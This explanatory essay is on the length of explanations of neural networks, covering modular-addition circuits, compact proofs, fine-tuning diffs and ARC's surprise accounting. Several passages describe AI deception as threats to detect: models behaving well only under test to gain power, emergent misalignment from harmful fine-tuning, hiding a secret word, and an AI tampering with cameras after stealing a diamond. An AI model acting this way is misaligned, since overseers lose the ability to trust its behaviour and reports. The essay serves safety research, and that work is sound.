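People often present an explanation as a few rules or a small diagram, and its user needs other things to apply it. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, counts these too. The paper considers explanations that take inputs, produce outputs and allow someone to check them without the original model. It treats such an explanation as a complete package, which may include:

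- decoders, which expand a compressed notation
- adapters, which convert inputs and outputs into the form that the rules use
- selectors, which determine which rule applies to which input
- corrections, for inputs where the rules give the wrong output
- a certificate, with which a reader can check the explanation

The behaviour to explain is a finite record of inputs and outputs. The paper proves that any exact package of this kind can be compiled into a simulator, a program that reproduces the record. The package can therefore be smaller than the shortest program with the same inputs and outputs by at most a constant coding overhead. The reasoning is the same as Rao's, since a complete explanation is itself a program for the behaviour. The paper also gives a way to find the missing length when an explanation looks too short.

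Suppose someone divides the invented population into 100 groups and explains the table with 100 rules, such as "everyone in group 1 lives in Vessin". Each rule is exact and fits on one line. But nobody can apply the rules without a list of who belongs to which group, and that list contains the whole table and takes 66,439 bits. A local explanation that works "for inputs like this one" can be longer than it looks for the same reason, if it takes a long list to define which inputs are alike.

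Sometimes the selector is simple. If the first 5,000 people on the list all lived in Vessin, one rule could cover them, and its selector could be specified by the number 5,000 alone, which takes about 13 bits. That would save about 33,000 bits. So the paper accepts that local and approximate explanations can help, provided the selector, the adapter or the set of disagreements with the model is simple.

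The approximate table takes 55,120 bits and gets 1,000 people wrong. To make it exact, we have to add which people those are and where they live, which takes the 11,319 bits from the count above. The total is 66,439 bits, the same as the full table. Reporting only the approximate table saves bits if the errors don't matter, but not if the reader has to look up the corrections elsewhere.

The bit counts for the invented networks also leave out an adapter, since they don't include the numbered list of names. A reader who starts with the name "Mira Tolland" has to find her number before using the table. Her name has 12 characters, which take 84 bits in plain text, so a list of 10,000 names of that length would take 840,000 bits, more than twelve times as many as the cities. A more compact adapter could be far shorter, but its length should still be counted. Leaving it out is misleading when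 comparing an explanation that comes with the list to one that doesn't, though it is fair if both use the same list.

In experiments on a variety of models, the paper found that counting the omitted parts made explanations much longer than they had appeared. It recommends that researchers report the full length. This seems right for anyone who claims that an explanation can replace the model, but it is too strict for a researcher whose explanation is meant to be used alongside the model, since the model then does much of what the decoders and selectors would otherwise do.

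### Conditions for applying the bounds

For the random table, we could avoid computing K by counting the possibilities. Nobody can do this for a real language model, because its training text contains regularities of every degree. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They argue instead from the history of text generation, which performed poorly until large language models arrived. This suggests that no short program can generate text well, which is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis. The theorem doesn't establish that the correct answers in ordinary use are complex enough to rule out a short explanation.

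Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so by this measure the short program for perfect Go is a good explanation, even though it would never finish in practice. *Explanation* (2023), which uses the same idea to define explanation, therefore ranks explanations by speed as well as shortness. Finding an explanation can also take too long. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* proves that some basic searches for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, are infeasible in general, even if an approximate answer would do. A short explanation could therefore exist without anyone being able to find it, so the theorems about length may overstate what people can achieve in practice.

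The bounds also depend on how much of the behaviour the explanation has to cover. An explanation of where 100 particular people live needs only 664 bits. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its application, and they advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Regulators probably can't get a short document that predicts everything a powerful model does. But if they want to know whether the network ever uses a person's city to find their country, the answer doesn't need to contain any addresses, because the question is about the procedure.

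Finally, the bounds assume that the explanation has to supply every fact itself. If the reader already has a population register r, the same counting argument gives a lower bound of K(y | x, r), the complexity of the answers for someone who has the register. If the register lists everyone's city, the minimum for the city table falls from about 66,439 bits to the length of a program that reads the list, perhaps a few hundred bits.

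## Is a short account relative to the training data or to a base model enough?

The combining network learned its addresses from training text, so someone who has the text doesn't need a population register. Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining a network by describing its architecture, loss (the measure of error that training reduces), learning rule and optimisation method, and then pointing to the data. Researchers already describe systems such as the image recogniser AlexNet and the Go-playing system AlphaGo this way, using a few equations for the design and relying on the data for the rest.

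Such an explanation is relative, meaning that we count its length after taking some body of knowledge as given. Here we take the training data D as given. If w stands for the trained weights, then

K(w | D) ≤ length of the training program + length of the random seed + c

The random seed is a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and c is a constant. A program of 100 lines with 40 characters each takes 28,000 bits, and a seed might take 64. The 14 billion bits that a model with 7 billion weights can hold are 500,000 times as many. The program hardly grows with the network either, since making a layer ten times wider adds one digit to the code. (This assumes that the computer does its arithmetic in the same order every time. Otherwise the rounding errors differ, and the recipe gives a slightly different network.)

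Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who knew nothing about training could do little with a finished network except use it for the task it already performs. Someone with the training recipe can build another network and change it. If Mira Tolland moves, they can correct the sentences about her and retrain. They can also explain why the network fails to learn some facts. Since Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored less when each fact appeared less often in training, counting how often the text mentions each person should help to predict whose address the network will fail to recall.

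The recipe determines the weights, but nobody can tell from reading it how the network will compute. In principle, the combining network and the direct network could come from the same text and the same program, with different seeds. To find out which one a seed produces, we would have to run the training and then test the result, for example by changing Vessin's country, which means studying a trained network again. The description is short only because K ignores running time, which here includes all of training.

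### A method that researchers found in the weights

Modular addition shows how much a recipe can leave out even when there are no facts to store. In this task, sums wrap round after a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 when p is 12. When p is 59, a table of all 3,481 answers takes about 20,500 bits, but one line of code can replace it. So the behaviour has a very short stand-alone explanation, which is that the network adds two numbers and takes the remainder, but this doesn't explain how the network does it.

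Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out by studying small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, after training. The networks had learned to treat addition as rotation. They represent each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle:

angle of a = 2πka/p

The frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to p go round the circle. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 at 180 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, where the 2 is. The network can add angles without ever computing them, because of identities such as

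cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gives every possible answer c a score, adding up the contributions of a handful of frequencies:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The correct answer gets the highest score because its angle matches exactly. With only one frequency, the margin over other answers would be small. For example, with p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. Higher frequencies separate them more clearly.

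The training program doesn't mention angles. Guessing the algorithm from the program is harder still because networks with a similar structure often use a different one, according to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The paper reports that changing the networks' width or the strength of their attention (the part of a transformer that mixes information from different inputs) can switch them abruptly from one algorithm to the other. The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. For 8 and 6, the halfway point is at 210 degrees, and doubling gives 420 again. But for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that networks compensate by also using twice the original frequency, at which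 opposite numbers land on the same point.

Studying training explains things that studying the finished network can't. These networks often memorise their training examples first, fail on new sums for a long time, and then improve suddenly, which is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been growing gradually before the improvement, and that the memorised answers were removed later. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. The generalising circuit is more efficient under weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. This explanation predicted two further effects, which experiments confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network trained further on less data loses its ability to handle new sums. The competition between circuits explains learning well, but the explanation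 relies on knowing about two circuits inside the network.

### Can theory get from the recipe to the mechanism?

Theorists have recently derived parts of the rotation method from the training process. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with very small starting weights. At first, the neurons (the network's small computing units) have almost no effect on the output. Each gradually aligns with whatever pattern would best reduce the error, until one grows large enough to matter. The active neurons then adjust together to reduce the error as far as they can, and the process repeats with the remaining error.

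For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern. Their theory predicts that the neurons turn into waves, and that the network learns the strongest frequency in the pattern first. They tested this on addition modulo 20 with a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time for each frequency. Other things being equal, halving a frequency's strength makes this minimum eight times longer.

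In the usual encoding all frequencies are equally strong, so something else must determine which one a neuron learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on sums with p = 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. They show that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the one that starts out large and well aligned between the layers wins. The random seed therefore helps determine each neuron's frequency.

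Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the start, which presupposes what researchers had already found in trained networks. They distinguish the reverse question of what a trained network does from the forward question of why training should produce it. Their own derivation starts with statistics of the training data. For any first number x, the correct answer is the second number shifted by x. Let S_x be the operation that shifts every number by x, and let F_r be a wave of frequency r. Then

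S_x F_r = e^(2πirx/P) × F_r

where P is the number after which sums wrap round. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, and waves are the only patterns for which this holds under every shift. Each frequency therefore develops almost independently early in training. If u_r, v_r and w_r are the amounts of frequency r in a neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer, then

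rate of change of u_r ≈ C × w_r × (conjugate of v_r) − λ × u_r

and similar equations hold for the other two. The first term makes the three amounts reinforce one another, while the weight decay λ shrinks them. Frequencies that start too weak die out, and the strongest of the rest takes over the neuron.

Wang and colleagues also showed that the strength of weight decay, λ, can determine whether a network learns a rule or only memorises its training examples. They gave 10 per cent of the training examples random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised every example, including the wrong ones, and got none of the new sums right. At λ = 0.0001 it got nearly all of them right while still remembering the wrong examples, and at 0.0005 it forgot the wrong ones. At 0.001 it failed to learn.

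These results do derive a mechanism from a recipe, and Wang and colleagues also correctly predicted which frequencies a network would use for another task, the logical operation XOR. But the derivations cover two-layer networks on simple tasks, mostly with very small starting weights, and the theorists working on addition knew from earlier studies what they had to explain. The derivations also add many pages to the recipe. To explain a network from a short recipe, someone has to work out the recipe's consequences, and nobody can yet do that for a large language model.

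### Describing a model by what changed

A model may also have a short description relative to another model. Engineers often fine-tune an existing model, called the base model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. We can then describe the new weights in two parts:

K(new weights) ≤ K(base weights) + K(new weights | base weights) + a small term

The second part can be tiny. The weights of a layer form a grid of numbers, and a rank-1 adapter changes the whole grid using one number for each row and one for each column:

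change in row i, column j = s × b_i × a_j

where s is a fixed scale. For a grid of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, 10,000 numbers determine all 25 million changes. At 16 bits each they fill 20 kilobytes.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used such an adapter to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow, harmful examples begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice. They asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and used another language model to grade the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply after the training.

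A 20-kilobyte adapter can't contain harmful answers to every possible question. The base model must supply the language and the knowledge, and the adapter changes how it uses them. This makes the adapter a good place to look for the cause of the change, but the adapter doesn't explain why the base model had a broad pattern of harmful behaviour that such a small change could bring out.

Even the change itself may be hard to interpret. Turner and colleagues reported that the adapter changed direction abruptly during training, which seemed to mark the move into misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn when they first trained on risky advice, but not when they switched to safe advice and then back to risky advice, so the turn didn't reliably track the model's behaviour. They also found at first that 40 safe examples could realign the model and that it then resisted further training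 on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

Comparing models can still reveal what someone trained a model to do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, and recorded the internal activity halfway through the network at the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They then averaged the difference:

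difference at position j = average of (activity in the fine-tuned model − activity in the original)

The difference in activity was related to the fine-tuning, even though the text was not. When Minder and colleagues translated this difference into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. When they added a multiple of the difference to the cat-loving model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer was about coffee for cat lovers.

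They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, giving a 2 for identifying the general subject and higher grades for identifying details.

| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| The differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
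| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences were thus much better evidence than conversation, though they usually revealed the subject of the training and not the details. How much they revealed also depended on how narrow the training was. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method therefore works best when the new material has a single theme, but such changes are already easier to describe.

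Such a comparison can leave the effects of a change unexplained. Recording that Vessin has joined another country takes about 11 bits. As in the earlier test, this changes about 100 people's answers in the combining network, but only the answer about Vessin in the direct network. The difference alone can't explain why, because the reason lies in what the two versions of each network share.

### Blueprints, engines and traces

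Perhaps length is the wrong thing to worry about. Someone who wants to know how cars work would learn more from a basic explanation of combustion engines than from a list of every panel and wire in a Toyota Corolla, however well that list balances detail and brevity. Someone studying a neural network may likewise want the principles by which it works, and be happy to leave most of the weights undescribed.

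One answer is that length does matter, but that the thing to shorten is the trace, a record of every arithmetical step when the network runs on every example in its training data. The network's weights are like a blueprint, and they are already compact compared with everything the network does. Suppose a seventeenth-century scholar learns that a spark can ignite petrol, and then gets a frame-by-frame account of a car in motion. Each step would make sense, and the account would eventually convince the scholar that such a machine can move, but nobody could hold all of it in mind at once. The trace is this kind of account, and we already have it for any neural network, since every step is simple arithmetic.

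On this view, understanding the engine is valuable because understanding one cycle is enough to understand millions of similar ones. The same view explains why the training recipe is so unsatisfying. The recipe is very short, but anyone who uses it to predict an answer has to train the network and then run it. A better explanation would let them predict the answer with less work.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

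Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measurement. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer and, by a count of its parts, 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

Gross and colleagues then tried to prove that each network's accuracy is at least some figure b. In each proof, they calculate b from the network's weights and give a general argument that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a figure above the true accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A good proof is short and gives a b close to the true accuracy.

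The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least zero needs no calculation.

To do better, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks work. Each network attends far more to larger numbers, giving any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also proved that a network of this design gets an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This leaves on the order of 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations to check.

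Shorter proofs avoid going through even these combinations. They check parts of the network separately and assume that the parts' errors combine in the worst possible way, which can make the estimate much too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes −5 in case A and +5 in case B, while another contributes +5 in case A and −5 in case B. The total is always 0, but adding the two worst values gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of a shared input from one part to the other before taking the worst values. In the example, this gives the correct total of 0.

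| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts checked separately, with averages moved | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Parts checked separately, without moving averages | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| No calculation | none | 0% |

Understanding the network cut the work needed for a proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next saving was much smaller and lowered the guaranteed accuracy far more. For proofs of the same length, a more accurate explanation also gave a better guarantee. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, and they gave better guarantees for networks in which this was closer to true.

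By this measure, the weights aren't an explanation just because they describe the network completely. A one-line statement that the network outputs the largest number isn't one either, because someone still has to prove it. But a proof with 2 million operations is for a computer to check. People can understand the general argument and the account of attention behind it, and the length of the calculation is only indirect evidence of how much they have understood.

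### How far the method reaches

Yip and colleagues applied the same test to modular addition, where earlier work had left a gap. Researchers knew which angles went into the network's main block of neurons and which came out, but had checked the step in between only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues explain it as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron provides one rectangle, with its own phase φ, and together they approximate

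∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

where the integral runs over a full circle, k now includes the factor 2π/p, and ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score from the rotation method. With this formula, Yip and colleagues could limit the block's error in a time proportional to its number of weights, without trying all p^2 inputs. "The neurons double the angle" was a short description before they did this, but it gave no reason why the neurons should do so.

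*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the approach to tasks such as finding the combined effect of two shuffles. Its explanation of the networks led to shorter proofs of better guarantees than earlier explanations had, which suggests that proofs can help to choose between rival accounts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to grade an explanation, whatever its source, for both accuracy and simplicity.

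These networks are all tiny, and there is reason to doubt that the proofs will scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of a network's matrices separately, each error was small. But they had no short argument that the errors wouldn't reinforce one another, and assuming the worst case made the guarantee worthless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, concludes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that guarantees of this kind are unrealistic for large networks. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including accidental ones, and it is often very hard to prove that no pattern exists. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π. ARC therefore works on explanations that estimate such errors instead of proving a limit on them.

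Stored facts also limit how much work an explanation can save. These proofs are relative explanations too, because the calculation can read the weights without counting them toward the explanation's length, but reading them still takes computation. Yip and colleagues treat a running time proportional to the number of weights as the best one can hope for. A brute-force proof that the combining network answers all 10,000 country questions correctly requires running it 10,000 times. Someone who understands the two tables still has to check 10,000 cities and 100 countries, so understanding the mechanism saves almost no work.

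Knowing the mechanism saves a lot of checking if the network can also determine whether two people live in the same country. Brute force has to try all 49,995,000 pairs of people. With the mechanism, we can check the 10,100 table entries once and then the 256 ways to compare two countries, which is about 4,800 times fewer cases. But no better understanding of the procedure can remove the 10,000 city entries from that total, because any one of them could be wrong while all the others are right.

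## Can learned facts be taken as given while the behaviour is explained?

Knowing the procedure doesn't save anyone from checking the 10,000 city entries, but an explanation can still leave them out by taking them as given. Let F be the facts, here the two tables, and let B be the network's behaviour, including its intermediate steps. Then

K(B) ≤ K(F) + K(B | F) + a small term

A self-contained explanation of the combining network needs about 67,300 bits, while a relative explanation, which takes F as given, needs only the 500-bit procedure.

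The explanation depends on the choice of F. If F is the finished list of 10,000 countries, a program that copies its input is an even shorter explanation, but it describes the direct network and gets the combining network wrong. An author could also put into F the thing that needs explaining. Suppose someone trained the combining network to give the right country when a question looks like a test and a wrong one at other times. If F includes the fact that the network answers test questions correctly, those answers need no further explanation, and readers don't learn that the network answers differently outside tests. This leaves open who decides what counts as a fact.

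ARC has had to work on this question because it wants to explain whole networks automatically. Its main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing only because doing so serves another goal. From the outside, such a model looks the same as one that behaves well without an ulterior goal.

### Counting surprise

ARC's alternative to proofs is what it calls heuristic explanations. They begin with a best guess based on the assumption that the parts of a system are unrelated, and the guess changes whenever someone points out a relationship. For the digits of π, the best guess is that one in ten is a 0.

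Researchers already reason this way about networks. When they find a neuron that detects curves and feeds into another curve detector, they assume that no third neuron cancels its effect. ARC tried the approach on one of the networks that Gross and colleagues trained to output the largest of four numbers. It approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the accuracy guaranteed by the proofs was.

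To compare heuristic explanations, ARC proposes a method called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happen to be so. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given only the explanation. Both are in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation.

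ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Recording this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

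The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none. In later layers, the two halves match. There are 15 pairs of positions to compare, so this pattern adds another 15 bits. It makes the two halves tend to disagree slightly, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75 to about 78 per cent and saves barely more bits than the pattern adds.

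The last pattern is that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. This adds 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it means the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
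|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

There is probably no better explanation than the last one. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then adding a negated copy of it, so there shouldn't be any other structure to find.

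Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, an older method for choosing between models of some data. That method also adds two lengths, one for the model and one for the data given the model. But if the data are 256 inputs that all give TRUE, minimum description length will select a circuit that always outputs TRUE, which is much simpler than the one we wanted to understand. Surprise accounting instead starts from the circuit we have and measures how well we can explain its behaviour.

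We can also learn more from a good explanation than from the tests that led to it. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, suggests starting from something that tests can establish, such as that a model does something harmful less than once in a million runs. Researchers would look for the best explanation of this and then use it to work out how rare the harm really is. For the circuit, Hilton thinks the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for someone who knows only that at least 99 per cent of inputs give TRUE, and that person could then use it to see that all of them do.

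Surprise accounting also gives a provisional rule for what counts as a fact. When a network has memorised something, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Almost no explanation of 10,000 random addresses has a lower total surprise than a table, so the city table meets the rule. If the combining network answers questions about both cities and countries, a separate table of 10,000 countries does not meet it, because the 500-bit procedure gets the same answers from the other two tables.

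But the rule is only as clear as the method of counting surprise. In the circuit, one choice between two gates clearly counts as one bit. For the weights of a language model, nobody has settled what the explanation's own surprise should include. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

### An explanation nobody reads

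ARC would accept an explanation as large as the model itself, as long as a computer can find it during training. Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, argues for this in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion weights. Christiano hopes that 175 billion numbers would be enough to explain why, for example, the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output. No person could read an explanation that long.

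How hard it is to find an explanation depends on how engineers find the model. If they tried random weights until something worked, a random search for an explanation the same size as the model would take no longer. If they made small random changes to the weights and kept the ones that helped, the argument would hold only if each improvement to the model required a change to the explanation that was no larger. Real training uses gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error and is harder to analyse, but Christiano thinks it very plausible that the argument applies there too.

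In this reply, Christiano accepts most of the case against short explanations. He grants that the explanation may contain all the network's world knowledge and that nobody may ever understand it. But he says nobody needs to, because a computer could use the explanation to distinguish between two reasons for the same behaviour. For example, if a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera, it may be predicting that a person will be there, or that someone will tamper with the camera.

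Christiano also gives a counterexample to the idea that explanations are never larger than models. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. As the game runs, some arrangements of cells may occur together more often than chance would suggest, and the only explanation may be a particular pattern of 250 cells. In principle, such a pattern can be larger than the rule by any amount.

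Christiano's solution is to also count the computation needed to run the model. For example, gliders, small patterns that move across the grid, can cause a noticeable regularity only if the grid is large enough for them to keep emerging from random cells. A search that examines random cells for as long as the game runs will therefore find gliders too. The revised claim is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He considered this plausible in 2022, but had neither a strong argument that it always holds nor a convincing counterexample.

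### Barack Obama and good behaviour

Even an explanation as large as the model can't cover everything, so the search needs some way to decide what to explain. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the plan is most likely to fail at this step. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons for this pattern, which include an election and the events that led to it, lie outside the network. Inside GPT-2, the pattern is an empirical regularity, meaning that it was learned from data and has no further explanation there. An explanation of the model should treat it as an axiom.

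"The model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to" can also look like a regularity learned from data. But treating it as an axiom too would hide the case where a model behaves well in tests because it is trying to gain power. ARC needs a method that takes learned facts as given but breaks this statement about behaviour into parts, such as a goal and a belief about how to reach it.

Facts about formal systems can raise the same difficulty as facts about the outside world. Hilton mentions the value of a queen relative to a pawn in chess. The rules of chess are formal, but a network may store a number for that value simply because it fits the results of many games. At the time, ARC thought such a number might also have no further explanation.

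ARC planned to avoid drawing a line between facts and behaviour. It would give explanations a score that reflected how important each thing was to explain, and limit the search for explanations to some percentage of the computation used for training. The search would explain the easiest and most important things first and, ideally, cover everything that could hide deception by the time it reached its limit. Researchers at ARC call this capacity allocation, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone can write a score that achieves it.

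Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity would seem better than one that just lists them. But a search rewarded for finding such connections could use up its resources working out Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it finds anything dangerous. This could go on indefinitely, because the world contains many connections that the model has missed.

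The direct network has the same problem on a small scale. If it also has to answer questions about cities, it holds the 66,439-bit table of cities, the 400-bit list of their countries and its own 40,000-bit table of people's countries, or 106,839 bits in total. A search for a shorter explanation would replace the last table with the 500-bit procedure, because that table follows from the other two. This saves 39,500 bits but gives a false account of the network, as the Vessin test would show.

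Matolcsi doesn't think it helps much to explain only how a model reasons and ignore what it has learned about the world. Knowledge and reasoning are probably hard to separate, and some of the knowledge matters. For example, if a model would join a coup on receiving some signal, estimating the danger requires an account of what the model has learned about how often such signals occur. Like human psychology, a model's reasoning may also have many quirks whose causes the model hasn't learned, so the search could waste its budget on those instead.

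ARC also considered starting from the harm. It would assume it had a program that reliably recognises catastrophic actions but is too slow for everyday use, then try to explain why this program so rarely raises an alarm about the model's actions. This could in theory direct the search to the relevant parts of the model, but Matolcsi knows of no method for tracing the alarm back to them.

### As much as the model knows

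When these questions came up, ARC often answered that an explanation needs only as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi says he never understood how to make this precise. A model may solve problems by running Python programs, searching the internet or asking people. To explain why it usually succeeds, we have to explain why Python works, what the internet contains and how people behave, and the weights don't contain all of that. If we use only what the model has learned about them, we seem to be explaining why it expects to succeed, which may differ from why it does succeed.

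Other agents raise a further problem, because we often explain what they do by their goals. We can explain why there will be food in the shop tomorrow by saying that the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, without knowing which lorry brings it. But suppose an AI has to protect a diamond in a vault, and we explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that the AI is competent and has the goal of making them show one. This explanation works equally well if the AI has stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras. Some explanations by goals are unavoidable in a world full of agents, and Matolcsi doesn't know how many to allow.

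These cases may not be as hopeless as he suggests, though. We could take as given that Python returns correct results, and then explain how the model decides what to run. The explanation would be about the model's real success, on the condition that Python works. That seems fine for a tool whose behaviour we can check separately, but it doesn't help with people or other AIs, whose behaviour is much harder to check.

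### Following the choices made in training

A commenter on Matolcsi's post replies that training already solves a problem of this kind. A network doesn't have enough weights to memorise separately facts such as that apples fall and that pears fall, but it does memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". This division emerges as gradient descent reduces the error, without anyone giving the network a rule for which facts to compress. The commenter hopes for a way of scoring explanations that works in parallel with training, so that an explanation treats something as an axiom only if the network does. By definition, a deceptive model behaves well for a reason, so its good behaviour would not be an axiom.

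This rule is right for the two invented networks. The combining network stores cities and works out people's countries from them, so the cities are axioms and the countries aren't. In the direct network, the countries are axioms. But to apply the rule we have to know which network we have, and that is what we wanted the explanation to tell us. The commenter relies on a search that would follow training closely enough to find this out by itself.

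Matolcsi sees no reason why a search for explanations would succeed by copying training. He isn't very surprised that training finds a productive model of the world, since training roughly favours simple models that fit the data. But this preference doesn't necessarily rule out models that scheme. The search for explanations has a harder task, because it must reliably explain scheming even when the scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, without spending effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

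An ARC researcher suggested the more modest aim of developing a formal theory of heuristic explanations that works for neural networks, expecting that uses would follow. Matolcsi replied that even this probably required an answer about empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in AI alignment could avoid the question, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

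The researcher could think of only one possible exception. A second network could generate all the inputs from random numbers, and a third could decide which outputs count as catastrophic. How often the first network causes a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical question. But to generate realistic inputs, the second network must have learned from real data, and what it learned would also need explaining. The researcher still preferred to work on the formal theory first, expecting the problem of empirical regularities to become more concrete once a theory existed.

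### ARC's answer in 2026

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a new answer in a long reply to Matolcsi's post. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. It will take as given only facts about the data, meaning the inputs that the network gets from the outside world.

This changes how ARC would treat the queen in chess. If losing its queen makes a model 96.2 per cent less likely to win against a particular opponent, that number follows from the rules and the two players' programs. The researcher thinks it should be possible to predict the number more accurately by analysing those programs than by playing out a sample of games. The earlier view was worrying because, if a queen's value can be a brute fact, it's hard to see why "the model tells the truth" can't be one too.

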